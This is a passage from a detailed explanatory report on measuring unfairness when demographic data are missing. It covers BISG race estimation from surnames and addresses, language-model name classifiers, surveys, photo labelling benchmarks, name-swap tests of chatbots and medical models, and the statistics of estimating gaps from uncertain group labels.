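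Small areas cause another problem. If the census counted no Hispanic residents in a block, someone named Garcia who lives there gets a zero probability of being Hispanic, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Such counts are often wrong. People move, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups. The Census Bureau also adds random noise to protect privacy. Such noise produces negative counts in the research version of the name tables, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

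Appel and colleagues describe a corrected version of BISG, called fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG), that Kosuke Imai and co-authors published in 2022. It treats each census count as an uncertain measurement, so a count of zero no longer rules a group out. It also adds longer lists of first, middle and last names from the voter files of six Southern states. In *Estimating Racial Disparities when Race is Not Observed*, Imai (2023) measured how often each method gave a random Asian person a higher probability of being Asian than a random person from another group. This happened 82% of the time with BISG and 91% with fBISG, compared with 50% by chance. For the residual "other" category, the figure was near 60% with both methods.

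### Accuracy among 1.85 million voters

Researchers can check these estimates only where people have reported their race or ethnicity. According to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), most US states don't ask about race when people register to vote. Most checks therefore use voter records from the few Southern states that do. Xin and colleagues took 1,851,858 voters from the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. They calculated BIFSG probabilities, gave each voter the label with the highest probability, and compared it with the race the voter had reported.

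| Group | Voters who reported this group | Voters given this label | Share of these labels that were right | Share of the group that got the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,307,952 | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Black | 433,825 | 379,681 | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 100,668 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 26,848 | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 54,639 | 36,709 | 20.0% | 13.4% |

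Overall, 81% of voters got the right label, but labelling every voter White would have been right 67% of the time.

The two percentages for each group measure different things. A company inviting Black users to a study would need the 73.9%, which is the share of invitations that would reach Black people. To find out how many of its Black users a test would count as Black, it would need the 64.7%. Xin and colleagues use the 73.9% when they describe accuracy for Black voters as relatively high. That is a fair description of the labels, but more than a third of Black voters got the wrong one, including 140,072 who were labelled White, or 32% of all Black voters. Another 82,036 White voters were labelled Black. They were only 7% of White voters, but they make up 22% of everyone labelled Black.

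The share of labels that are right also depends on who is in the data. Suppose a product's users are 90% White and 10% Black, and the method has the same error rates as in North Carolina, where it labelled 64.7% of Black people and 6.6% of White people as Black. Only 52% of the users it labelled Black would then be Black. With equal numbers of Black and White users, the figure would be 91%. A company therefore can't assume that the 73.9% from North Carolina applies to its own customers.

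Appel and colleagues mention an alternative to always choosing the most likely group, which is to assign a group only if its probability is at least 75% and otherwise record "unknown". The person in the worked example, who has a 71.4% probability of being Black, would be labelled Black under the highest-probability rule and "unknown" under this one. A higher cut-off makes each label more reliable but leaves more people without one.

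The analyst can also keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person a label. Chasalow and colleagues tried both approaches with BISG on Florida's voter file. Counting each voter as their most likely race made the White share of the electorate 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities made the White share 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. Averaging works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the people given a 90% probability of being Hispanic are Hispanic.

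### Who is misjudged

The method often misclassifies Black people who live in mostly White areas as White. Appel and colleagues explain that many enslaved people took, or had to take, their owners' surnames. Black and White Americans therefore still share many names, and the method has to rely on the address to tell them apart. Suppose the person in the worked example moves to an area that is home to 10 of every 100,000 White Americans, 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 others. The estimated probability that the person is Black falls from 71% to 5%.

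These errors vary with income because wealthier neighbourhoods are more often mostly White. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that BISG misjudged about 40% of Black voters in the poorest North Carolina ZIP code areas and over 65% in the richest. A bank that used BISG to check how it treats well-off Black customers would count many of them as White. Such errors can also make a measured gap between groups too small or too large.

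Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the link with income to rare surnames, for which BISG has only the address to go on. Rare surnames can't be the main explanation for Black Americans, because according to Appel and colleagues' figures, 97% of them have a listed surname.

Surnames acquired through marriage or adoption can also cause errors. If a White woman takes her husband's surname, Garcia, the analyst starts from a table in which 91% of Garcias are Hispanic. Her address would have to be about ten times as typical of non-Hispanic people as of Hispanic people for the estimate to favor non-Hispanic. Her first name may help, which is one argument for BIFSG. If she hyphenates two surnames, the result may not be in the table at all. The North Carolina results don't show how many of the errors arise in these ways.

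BISG handles multiracial people badly because it treats the groups as mutually exclusive. The census tables have a category for two or more races, but few names or neighbourhoods are typical of it, so its estimated probability is usually tiny. A result of 50% Black and 50% White means that the analyst can't tell which group the person belongs to, not that the person is probably of mixed descent.

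Estimates are generally least accurate for small groups. In North Carolina, only 13% of voters in the "other" category got the right label, and four in five of the "other" labels were wrong. The 2020 name tables predate OMB's Middle Eastern or North African category, so BISG can't identify people in that category until the Census Bureau publishes new tables. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite reports that BISG also performs worse for younger people, possibly because the census data are old.

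### Language models as name classifiers

Large language models were trained on many texts that mention people's names alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality, so they may be able to classify names without a census table. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested this by giving models a voter's full name and county and asking for a single racial category. The main samples contained 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The results are therefore not comparable with the 81% above, which came from a mostly White population.

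Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina, compared with 78.0% and 78.4% for BISG with first and middle names added. The biggest improvement was for Black voters, with Gemini correctly classifying 80.0% of them in North Carolina and BISG 65.2%. Gemini was less accurate than BISG for White voters, at 84.4% against 92.9%. It also depended less on the address, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point without the county. Across North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, using a language model nearly halved the tendency to misclassify Black voters in richer areas as White.

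The models seem unlikely to have succeeded simply by memorising the voter files, because they also beat standard BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are never posted publicly, and did well on invented names.

Choosing an accurate model is difficult. Dasanaike compared 35 models in four states, and at the lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with first and middle names in every state. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in all four states. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini used more reasoning, it labelled 91% of the balanced sample White, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. Before relying on a model, a company would need to test it on a sample of people whose race it knows.

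Language models also have practical drawbacks. Most return a label without a usable probability, and when Dasanaike extracted probabilities from GPT-4o, they were overconfident and less well calibrated than BISG's. Using a commercial model means sending customers' names to another company. Models that a company can download and run itself avoid this, and the best of them came close to BISG with first and middle names. Nobody can fully explain to a regulator or a court why a language model chose a particular label, whereas anyone can trace a BISG estimate back to two public tables and a multiplication.

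### Outside the United States

BISG needs a table of names by ethnic group and counts of each group in small areas. Chasalow and colleagues note that such name tables rarely exist outside the United States. Some countries, such as France, legally restrict collecting racial and ethnic data. Even in the United States, the tables cover only broad racial categories and can't be used to estimate religion or detailed ethnic origin.

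Chasalow and colleagues propose a version called ℓBISG, which replaces the name table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The researchers use the lists to sort similar names into clusters, then look at where each cluster is common. The lists don't give probabilities directly, because a list of Asian surnames will include Lee whether or not most local Lees are Asian.

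Suppose one region is 80% group X and 20% group Y, and another is 30% X and 70% Y. A cluster of names covers 17% of people in the first region and 9.5% in the second. If a is the share of X with such names and b is the share of Y, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 17% and 0.3a + 0.7b = 9.5%. The solution is a = 20% and b = 5%, and these numbers can replace the missing table. With more groups, the analyst needs at least as many regions as groups. In tests on American voter files, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter register, the method performed about as well as BISG where the researchers could compare the two. The method usually still needs figures on where each group lives, but it can work without them if the name lists are good enough.

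Asking a language model directly requires no tables, but its accuracy varies widely with how clearly names indicate a person's group. Dasanaike tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on the seven largest religious sects in Lebanon, where the register records each voter's sect. The model identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34% of Greek Catholics. In India, it identified the caste category of 75% of people in land records from Bihar, where names often indicate caste, and 58% of village council heads in Rajasthan, where they often do not. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini labelled 0.2% of a sample of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% of the population in the census. Many Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names.

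## Asking people, judging photographs and building test cases

Besides estimating race from names and addresses, a company can test for fairness by asking people which groups they belong to, having someone judge their photographs, or running invented test cases that involve no real users. A survey can cover sexual orientation or a hidden disability, which neither a surname nor a photograph reliably reveals. A test case can show how a product responds to an identity that no user has disclosed.

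### Asking people

Bogen describes two ways of asking. Some organisations ask everyone. US employers and mortgage lenders, for example, must invite all applicants to identify themselves, though applicants can decline. Others ask only a sample, or keep asking until they have enough answers for a statistical test. Technology companies mostly take the second approach, perhaps because they expect users to resent the question. YouTube invited its creators to state their gender, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity to check how its search and recommendation systems treat videos from different communities. LinkedIn and Meta have also run voluntary surveys.

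The tester then matches each answer to what the product did for that person and compares the groups. If everyone answered truthfully, no other method would measure self-identified groups better. But few people answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Bogen reports that some communities decline or misreport more often than others, probably because earlier data collection harmed them. Bogen also reports that stigma stops some people from disclosing a disability. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that job applicants may hide their gender in fields that the other gender dominates.

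Statisticians often correct for uneven response by reweighting, which makes each answer from an under-represented group count for more. This corrects the groups' sizes, but the people who answered may still differ from the rest of their group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app's identity check locks out 400 of 8,000 genuine users in group A (5%) and 240 of 2,000 in group B (12%). The company then asks all of them which group they belong to. Of the users who got through, 20% answer. Locked-out users have less reason to help the company, and only 5% of those in group A and 2.5% of those in group B answer.

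The company gets answers from 1,540 people in group A, 20 of whom were locked out, and from 358 people in group B, 6 of whom were locked out. The measured rates are 1.3% and 1.7%, so the gap has shrunk from seven percentage points to less than half a point. Counting every answer from group B twice would not change its rate.

The company's logs can help, because they include people who ignored the survey. The check locked out 6.4% of all users but only 1.4% of those who answered. If the company weights the answers to match the logs, the estimated lockout rates become 6.1% for group A and 7.7% for group B. The gap is still much too small, because locked-out users in group B were half as likely to answer as those in group A. The company can't detect this difference in response rates without knowing which group the people who didn't answer belong to.

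Getting more people to answer is therefore better than adjusting the answers of a few. Bogen reports that Microsoft researchers found people with disabilities were open to sharing data if it would help disabled people, and were most comfortable when disability organisations helped collect it.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Legal definitions of disability can be much narrower than the way people describe themselves. Someone who is hard of hearing might answer "no" to "Do you have a disability?" and "yes" to "Do you have difficulty hearing?", so two companies with the same users could report different numbers of disabled people. Write-in boxes help people whom the listed categories leave out, but somebody then has to sort the answers into categories. LinkedIn, for instance, tells users that it may put "Korean" under "East Asian".

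Finer categories can show differences within broad ones, but each contains fewer people. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. If a form splits "Asian" into six groups, some may fall below 2%, and auditors could leave them out.

### Judging photographs

Human annotators or software can label a photograph with the group the person appears to belong to. The result is a perceived characteristic, such as the perceived race that Airbnb used to study how hosts treat guests.

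Software is cheaper than annotators, but its mistakes can distort a fairness test. Researchers at Sony found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation. A company that sorted its users with such a model might count long-haired men as women. The software may also mislabel or miss the same people the product fails. If the product's face detector misses some faces in poor light, and the labelling software relies on a similar detector, those people get no label and drop out of the test.

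Many tests of computer vision label skin tone instead of race. The best-known early example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a face. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Wang, Yin and colleagues explain that the study avoided racial labels because these labels change over time and from place to place, and because people in one racial category can look very different.

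A skin-tone test shows whether software works less well on dark skin, but not directly whether it works less well for Black people, because a light-skinned Black woman counts in the lighter group and a dark-skinned Indian man in the darker one. Discrimination law mostly concerns race, so a company may need labels for both skin tone and race.

Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to describe how skin burns and tans in the sun. It originally covered only white skin, and only two types were added later for brown and black skin, so it distinguishes few darker tones. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022 with the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail.

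Lighting and cameras change how skin looks, so a photograph may not show a person's usual skin tone, whichever scale is used. Sony therefore asked the people in its photographs to choose from colour palettes both their natural skin tone and their apparent skin tone in each picture.

To check labels like these, a tester can have several people label the same photographs and measure how often they agree. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony did this. Each of its contractors labelled a sample of 70 images three times, with different workers each time. For features such as hair colour, Sony measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels that two annotators both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator picks "black" and "brown" and the other picks only "brown",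 the score is 1/2. Sony generally accepted scores above 0.75. When annotators can choose only one option, each comparison scores 1 or 0, so an average of 0.75 means that the annotators disagreed in a quarter of the comparisons.

High agreement between annotators doesn't make a label correct, since two annotators may both label a man White when he identifies as Hispanic. Sony could not check agreement on age, ancestry or pronouns, because only the person in the photograph could supply them, so it looked only for systematic errors in those answers.

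### Photographs that people agreed to share

Researchers long relied on photographs collected from the web without consent, so even tests for bias used ethically doubtful data. Sony tried to avoid this with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The photographs come from 81 jurisdictions (Sony AI, *What is FHIBE?*). A company runs its model on them and compares the errors across age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and other features, so it doesn't need demographic labels for its own users.

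Everyone in the photographs signed a consent form warning that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. They can withdraw later and keep their pay. If they do, Sony has to remove their data, publish a new version of the dataset and email everyone who downloaded the old one to tell them to delete it. Deletion depends on the downloaders' cooperation, and it doesn't affect software or publications that have already used the photographs.

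Sony required its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage. The photographs cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about another $450,000. The total comes to roughly $74 per image, excluding the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers.

Sony also limited the personal details it asked for and published. It recorded pronouns instead of gender identity or sex, because people more often disclose pronouns publicly, as the project's leader explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). It published disability information only as totals. It also recorded the region of a person's ancestry instead of race, so a US company can't use FHIBE to compare results across the racial categories in American law without first deciding how ancestry corresponds to them.

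In *FHIBE*, a post on a Springer Nature website, the Sony team reports that models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, although this varied by model and task. The team tested models including RetinaFace, which detects faces, and ArcFace, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. BLIP-2, a model that describes images, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with crime. According to the post, BLIP-2 also linked African ancestry with rural settings, but Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) attributes this to CLIP. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the newest models.

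FHIBE is also small for the comparisons it is meant for. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would put about 40 people in each. If a face detector failed on 5% of people in one group and 10% in another, a tester would expect two failures in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The actual groups are uneven, with too many young people and too few older ones. Contractors also met their targets for each characteristic separately, without mixing the characteristics. At one point the collection had a range of skin tones, but only White people were swimming or doing yoga, while others stood in front of plain backgrounds. A tester could have mistaken an effect of the setting for an effect of skin tone.

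The people in FHIBE may also differ from a product's users. Sony excluded children because their consent is difficult to obtain. It also excluded residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Participants had to pass a short English test and use a camera of at least eight megapixels, and Sony rejected most blurry pictures. A bank whose customers verify their identity on old phones in dim rooms could find a larger gap among them than it would with FHIBE.

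Sony bans using the photographs in FHIBE to train models to guess race or gender. It also bans using them to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, and some high-risk tools for work, education and immigration. Sony presumably wanted to avoid helping people build such tools, but the ban also stops their makers from using FHIBE to test for bias where a biased system could do the most damage.

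### Changing a name or a stated identity

A tester can avoid using personal data by making two versions of an input that differ only in a signal of identity, then comparing the outputs. The experiment with 83,000 made-up job applications worked this way. A company can test a CV-screening tool the same way before using it on real applicants. Researchers call the underlying ideal counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision about someone should be the same as it would be if they belonged to a different group.

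Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so a single pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study, first published by OpenAI in 2024, that addressed this problem. The researchers took the first message from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a name typical of a woman or a man, or of an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White person. They tested six models on 66 common tasks and had GPT-4o judge whether giving one answer to one group and the second answer to another would amount to a harmful stereotype.

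They defined the score for a message as

h = Pr(harmful stereotype) − Pr(the same stereotype in reverse)

One user asked for simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time for the name Anthony and about half the time for Ashley. Ashley therefore gets education and Anthony engineering in about 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. If a judge considers the first pattern harmful, the score is the difference between the two, 0.45. If both names got engineering half the time, each pattern would occur in 25% of pairs and the score would be zero.

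The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which answer belonged to which group. When they had included that information, the model labeled almost any difference harmful, even after they swapped the groups.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found that answers were equally good for every group of names. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. They were most common when users asked for a story. There were also subtler differences, such as slightly simpler language in answers to users with women's names.

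The results for gender are more convincing than those for race. GPT-4o and human raters agreed on the direction of a stereotype 90% of the time for gender, but only 74% for Black and White names, 68% for Asian and White names and 42% for Hispanic and White names. GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have missed some of the racial ones. OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

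Later studies have tried to identify what a model reacts to when its answer changes. A name can suggest class and age as well as race, and a model might respond to any of these. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how models prioritise emergency patients, changes gender and name together and then separately in 9,346 patient descriptions. In one version "Keisha" becomes "Aaliyah", another name that suggests a Black woman. If that changes the decision as often as a change of gender does, the tester can't attribute the effect to gender.

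*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares patients whose race the text states with patients whose names only suggest it. A model might behave well when the text includes the word "Black" and differently when it gives only a name. The study uses several names for each group so that no result depends on a single name. But the researchers chose some of the Hispanic and Asian names themselves without checking which race people associate with them.

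Stating any identity may also change the answer. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to people in distress, adds a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" to the start of otherwise identical posts. Each post has 16 versions, including some that state majority identities such as White and straight, one with no added sentence, and two in which the writer is a student or a teacher. If "I'm a teacher" makes a chatbot warmer by the same amount as "I'm Muslim", religion did not cause the change. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) combines age, gender and nationality into eight identities, so a tester can check whether, say, older immigrant women get worse answers than any one of those characteristics would predict.

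A tester can also rewrite a message in another dialect, such as African American English. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that dialect may be the most important feature to examine in software that detects toxic language. Dialect is harder to change in isolation than a name, because rewriting the message may also change its meaning or formality.

### One word in a patient's record

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of medical models by adding one word to 120 real emergency cases. "A 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male", or White, Hispanic or Asian. Each team had five copies of the same model. Every copy first assessed the patient alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the answers of some or all of the others. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The study used five models and four team designs. The designs differed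 in which answers each copy could see.

The main measure was triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, rated from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table compares the Black and White versions of each case. The middle columns cover the models' answers before any discussion, and the last column shows how much more urgent the team's final decision was, on average, for the Black version.

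| Model | Answers that changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Final gap across the four designs, in triage levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

The Black version came out as more urgent in all 20 combinations of model and design. If the word made no difference, random variation should make each version the more urgent one about equally often. The effect is small, as a gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, one patient in 20 moved up one level. The individual figures are rough because they come from only 120 cases, but their consistent direction is good evidence that the word affects the models' answers.

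Discussion among the five copies didn't remove the gap, because they all had the same tendency and were given only one version of the patient. Someone reading a single patient's file wouldn't notice anything wrong either. In a further run in which the models also generated explanations, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues then tried several fixes. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the word from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 and often did not reduce it, because the earlier answers already reflected the word. Asking every copy to watch for its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

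Giving each of the five copies a different version of the patient worked better. When all the copies could see each other's answers, the difference between the copy that read "Black" and the copy that read "White" fell by 67% to 94%. When each copy saw only the previous one's answer, this difference grew for three of the models. These figures measure disagreement within the team, so they aren't directly comparable with the gaps in the table. A simpler fix was to leave the race word out of every copy's input, which necessarily reduced the gap to zero and kept accuracy about the same. This fix would be less reliable with hospital records that contain other clues to race.

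The researchers consider faster care for Black patients a harm too, because emergency departments have limited capacity and unnecessary tests carry risks. That is reasonable if the word "Black" is unrelated to how ill the patient is. They also compared some of the decisions with the urgency levels in the hospital's records. Every model gave more of the Black versions than the White versions a level more urgent than the recorded one.

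### How real users differ from test cases

A swap test can show that a signal caused a different answer, which a comparison of real users rarely can. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and that changing a name can't reveal any bias that results. A chatbot might treat Keisha and Emily identically when they send the same message, yet give Keisha worse answers in ordinary use because it misunderstands her dialect.

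Many users also never send the signal. ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time of OpenAI's study, so a harmful reaction to names could not affect the rest. Similarly, the reaction that Wang and colleagues measured in the emergency cases might never occur at a hospital whose records leave out race, unless the models inferred race from something else in the file.

Some products can't be tested by swapping names or stated identities. Changing the name on a speech recogniser's account doesn't change the user's accent, so a recogniser that gets twice as many words wrong for one group would still pass. The pymetrics games had neither names nor stated identities to change.

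## Measuring a gap when group labels are uncertain

A company that compares its real users by estimated group can get the wrong gap even when the estimates are right about most people. Cory McCartan, Imai and three colleagues tested this on a million North Carolina voters, for whom BISG's most likely group was correct about 80% of the time. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats. When the researchers used the BISG labels instead of reported race, they measured a gap of 32.5 points.

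### Two estimators

The threshold estimator gives each person one label, either the most likely group or any group whose probability passes a cut-off. It then compares people with different labels. Let yᵢ be 1 if the product failed user i and 0 if it did not, and let Lᵢ be 1 if user i has the label for the group and 0 otherwise. The group's estimated error rate is

threshold rate = Σ Lᵢyᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

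The weighted estimator skips the labels and uses the group probability qᵢ directly:

weighted rate = Σ qᵢyᵢ / Σ qᵢ

A user with a 71% probability of being Black and a 25% probability of being White counts as 0.71 of a Black user and 0.25 of a White user. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues proposed this estimator because a cut-off discards the uncertainty in the probabilities.

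### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a product fails 10% of Black users and 5% of everyone else, and its users resemble the North Carolina voters whom Xin and colleagues labelled. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black. Of the people labelled White, 10.7% were Black. The measured error rates are then

labelled Black: 0.739 × 10% + 0.261 × 5% = 8.7%

labelled White: 0.107 × 10% + 0.893 × 5% = 5.5%

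The true gap is 5 percentage points, but the measured gap is 3.2 because each labelled group includes people from both true groups, which brings the two rates closer together. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.739 − 0.107, or 0.632.

How much the measured gap shrinks depends on the racial mix of the product's users. In the earlier example with 90% White and 10% Black users, only 52% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 4% of the people labelled White were also Black. With those labels, the same 5-point gap would be measured as 2.4 points.

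An analyst who knew these percentages could divide the measured gap by 0.632 to recover the true one. But the calculation assumes that, within each true group, labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that the product fails Black users labelled White as often as it fails Black users labelled Black. That may well be false, because Black people mislabelled as White tend to live in whiter and richer areas, where they may have newer phones or a different accent.

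Suppose the product fails 13% of the Black users who get the right label and 4.5% of those who don't. The average for all Black users is still 10%, because 64.7% of them get the right label. The measured rates are now 10.9% and 4.9%, so the measured gap is 6 points, larger than the true gap.

### Shrinkage and exaggeration in the same data

Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices. They matched each of their 1.85 million voters with the average monthly premium that a comparison website gave for the voter's ZIP code, age group and gender. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then used regression to calculate how much more each group paid than White voters did.

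| Group | Extra monthly premium in dollars, using reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Using estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then compared the estimated groups. With these averages, people labelled Black paid $2.08 more than the true White average, and people labelled White paid $0.37 more. The estimated gap is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true gap of $2.66.

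With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters rose to $3.42, or 29% more than the true gap, probably because ZIP code affects both the label and the price. Black voters in mostly Black ZIP codes are more likely to be labelled correctly, and they also faced higher premiums than Black voters elsewhere. The group labelled Black therefore included a disproportionate number of people from ZIP codes with high premiums.

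Statistical controls did not remove the exaggeration. Adjusted for age and gender, the Black coefficient was 2.550 with reported race and 3.263 with estimated race. Adjusting also for the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment lowered these to 1.736 and 2.272. For Asian voters, the two coefficients were nearly equal, at 1.180 and 1.183.

These errors may be larger or smaller for a real insurer. In this dataset, everyone of the same age group and gender in a ZIP code has the same premium, whereas real premiums also depend on a person's credit and driving record. But Colorado's draft test for life insurers also puts estimated race into a regression, so an insurer could pass or fail because of labelling errors.

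### What weighting gets wrong

Weighting uses more information than labeling, but it was less accurate in the voter test. It estimated the 54.6-point difference in Democratic registration as 24.1 points.

A small invented example shows why. A product has 2,000 users in one area, 1,000 with one surname and 1,000 with another. Users with the first surname are 80% Black and 20% White, and those with the second are 10% Black and 90% White. The product again fails 10% of Black users and 5% of White users, so it fails 90 people with the first surname and 55 with the second.

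The weighted estimator assigns 72 of the first surname's failures, or 80%, to Black users. The true number is 80, because Black users have a higher failure rate than White users with the same name. For the second surname, it assigns 5.5 failures to Black users, when the true number is 10. The weighted error rates are 77.5/900 = 8.6% for Black users and 67.5/1,100 = 6.1% for White users, so the estimated gap is 2.5 points instead of 5.

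The general result takes a few lines. Let A be 1 if a person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, Y the outcome, Z the proxies and p the share of all users who belong to the group. Assume that the probabilities are calibrated, so that q(Z) is the true share of group members among people with proxies Z. E means an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when group members have higher values of Y than non-members. Among people with the same proxies,

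E[AY | Z] = q(Z) × E[Y | Z] + Cov(A, Y | Z)

Averaging over all users gives

E[AY] = E[q(Z)Y] + E[Cov(A, Y | Z)]

The group's true rate is E[AY]/p, and with many users its weighted rate approaches E[q(Z)Y]/p. The weighted rate is therefore too low by E[Cov(A, Y | Z)]/p. For everyone else the weights are 1 − q(Z) and the covariance changes sign, so their weighted rate is too high by E[Cov(A, Y | Z)]/(1 − p). Subtracting one rate from the other gives

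weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / (p(1 − p))

Chen and colleagues proved the result for each group's rate, and the formula for the gap follows from it. The covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between members' and non-members' rates among people with the same proxies. In the surname example, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.8 points for the first surname and 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 points for the second. These average 0.625. Since p is 0.45, the error is 0.625/(0.45 × 0.55), or 2.5 points, as before.

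Better proxies reduce this error because q(1 − q) approaches zero as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, but adding more users does not reduce it. The error in a group's own rate also tends to be larger for minority groups, as Imai points out, because the formula divides by the group's share.

### When the bias reverses

The weighted gap is too small when the group that does worse overall also does worse among people with the same proxies, and too large when that group does better among them.

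Chen and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary lenders. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The analyst estimates each applicant's group from the neighbourhood alone. The first two lenders in the table are theirs, and the third was added for comparison.

| Lender's policy | True gap in approval rates | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
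|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich area, and 20% and 30% in the poor area | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Approves 70% of the advantaged group and 50% of the disadvantaged group in both areas | 20 points | 8 points | 3.2 points |

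When the lender's decisions depend only on neighbourhood, the weighted estimate is exactly right. The threshold estimator treats everyone in the rich area as advantaged and everyone in the poor area as disadvantaged, so its estimate is the difference between neighbourhoods. Both estimates are too large when the lender slightly favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood, and too small when decisions depend only on the applicant's group.

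Real mortgage data fell between these cases. Chen and colleagues used the census tract, a small area used for statistics, to estimate race in about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had also reported their race. The threshold estimator overstated the White–Black and White–Hispanic gaps in approval, and the weighted estimator understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which is the condition under which the weighted estimator understates the gap.

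Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% exaggerated the gap further and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off looked better only because two errors partly cancelled out, so Chen and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere. They believe that differences between neighbourhoods account for most of the exaggeration that earlier studies found with BISG. In the voter test, however, the threshold estimator underestimated the gap. An analyst can't tell whether it will overestimate or underestimate a gap without knowing how place and race each affect the outcome.

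### Regressing on the probabilities

Instead of weighting, an analyst can use regression to measure how the outcome changes as the group probability rises. In the surname example, the error rate rises from 5.5% to 9% as the probability of being Black rises from 0.1 to 0.8. An increase of 3.5 points over a change of 0.7 is equivalent to 5 points over a change from 0 to 1, and 5 points is the true gap.

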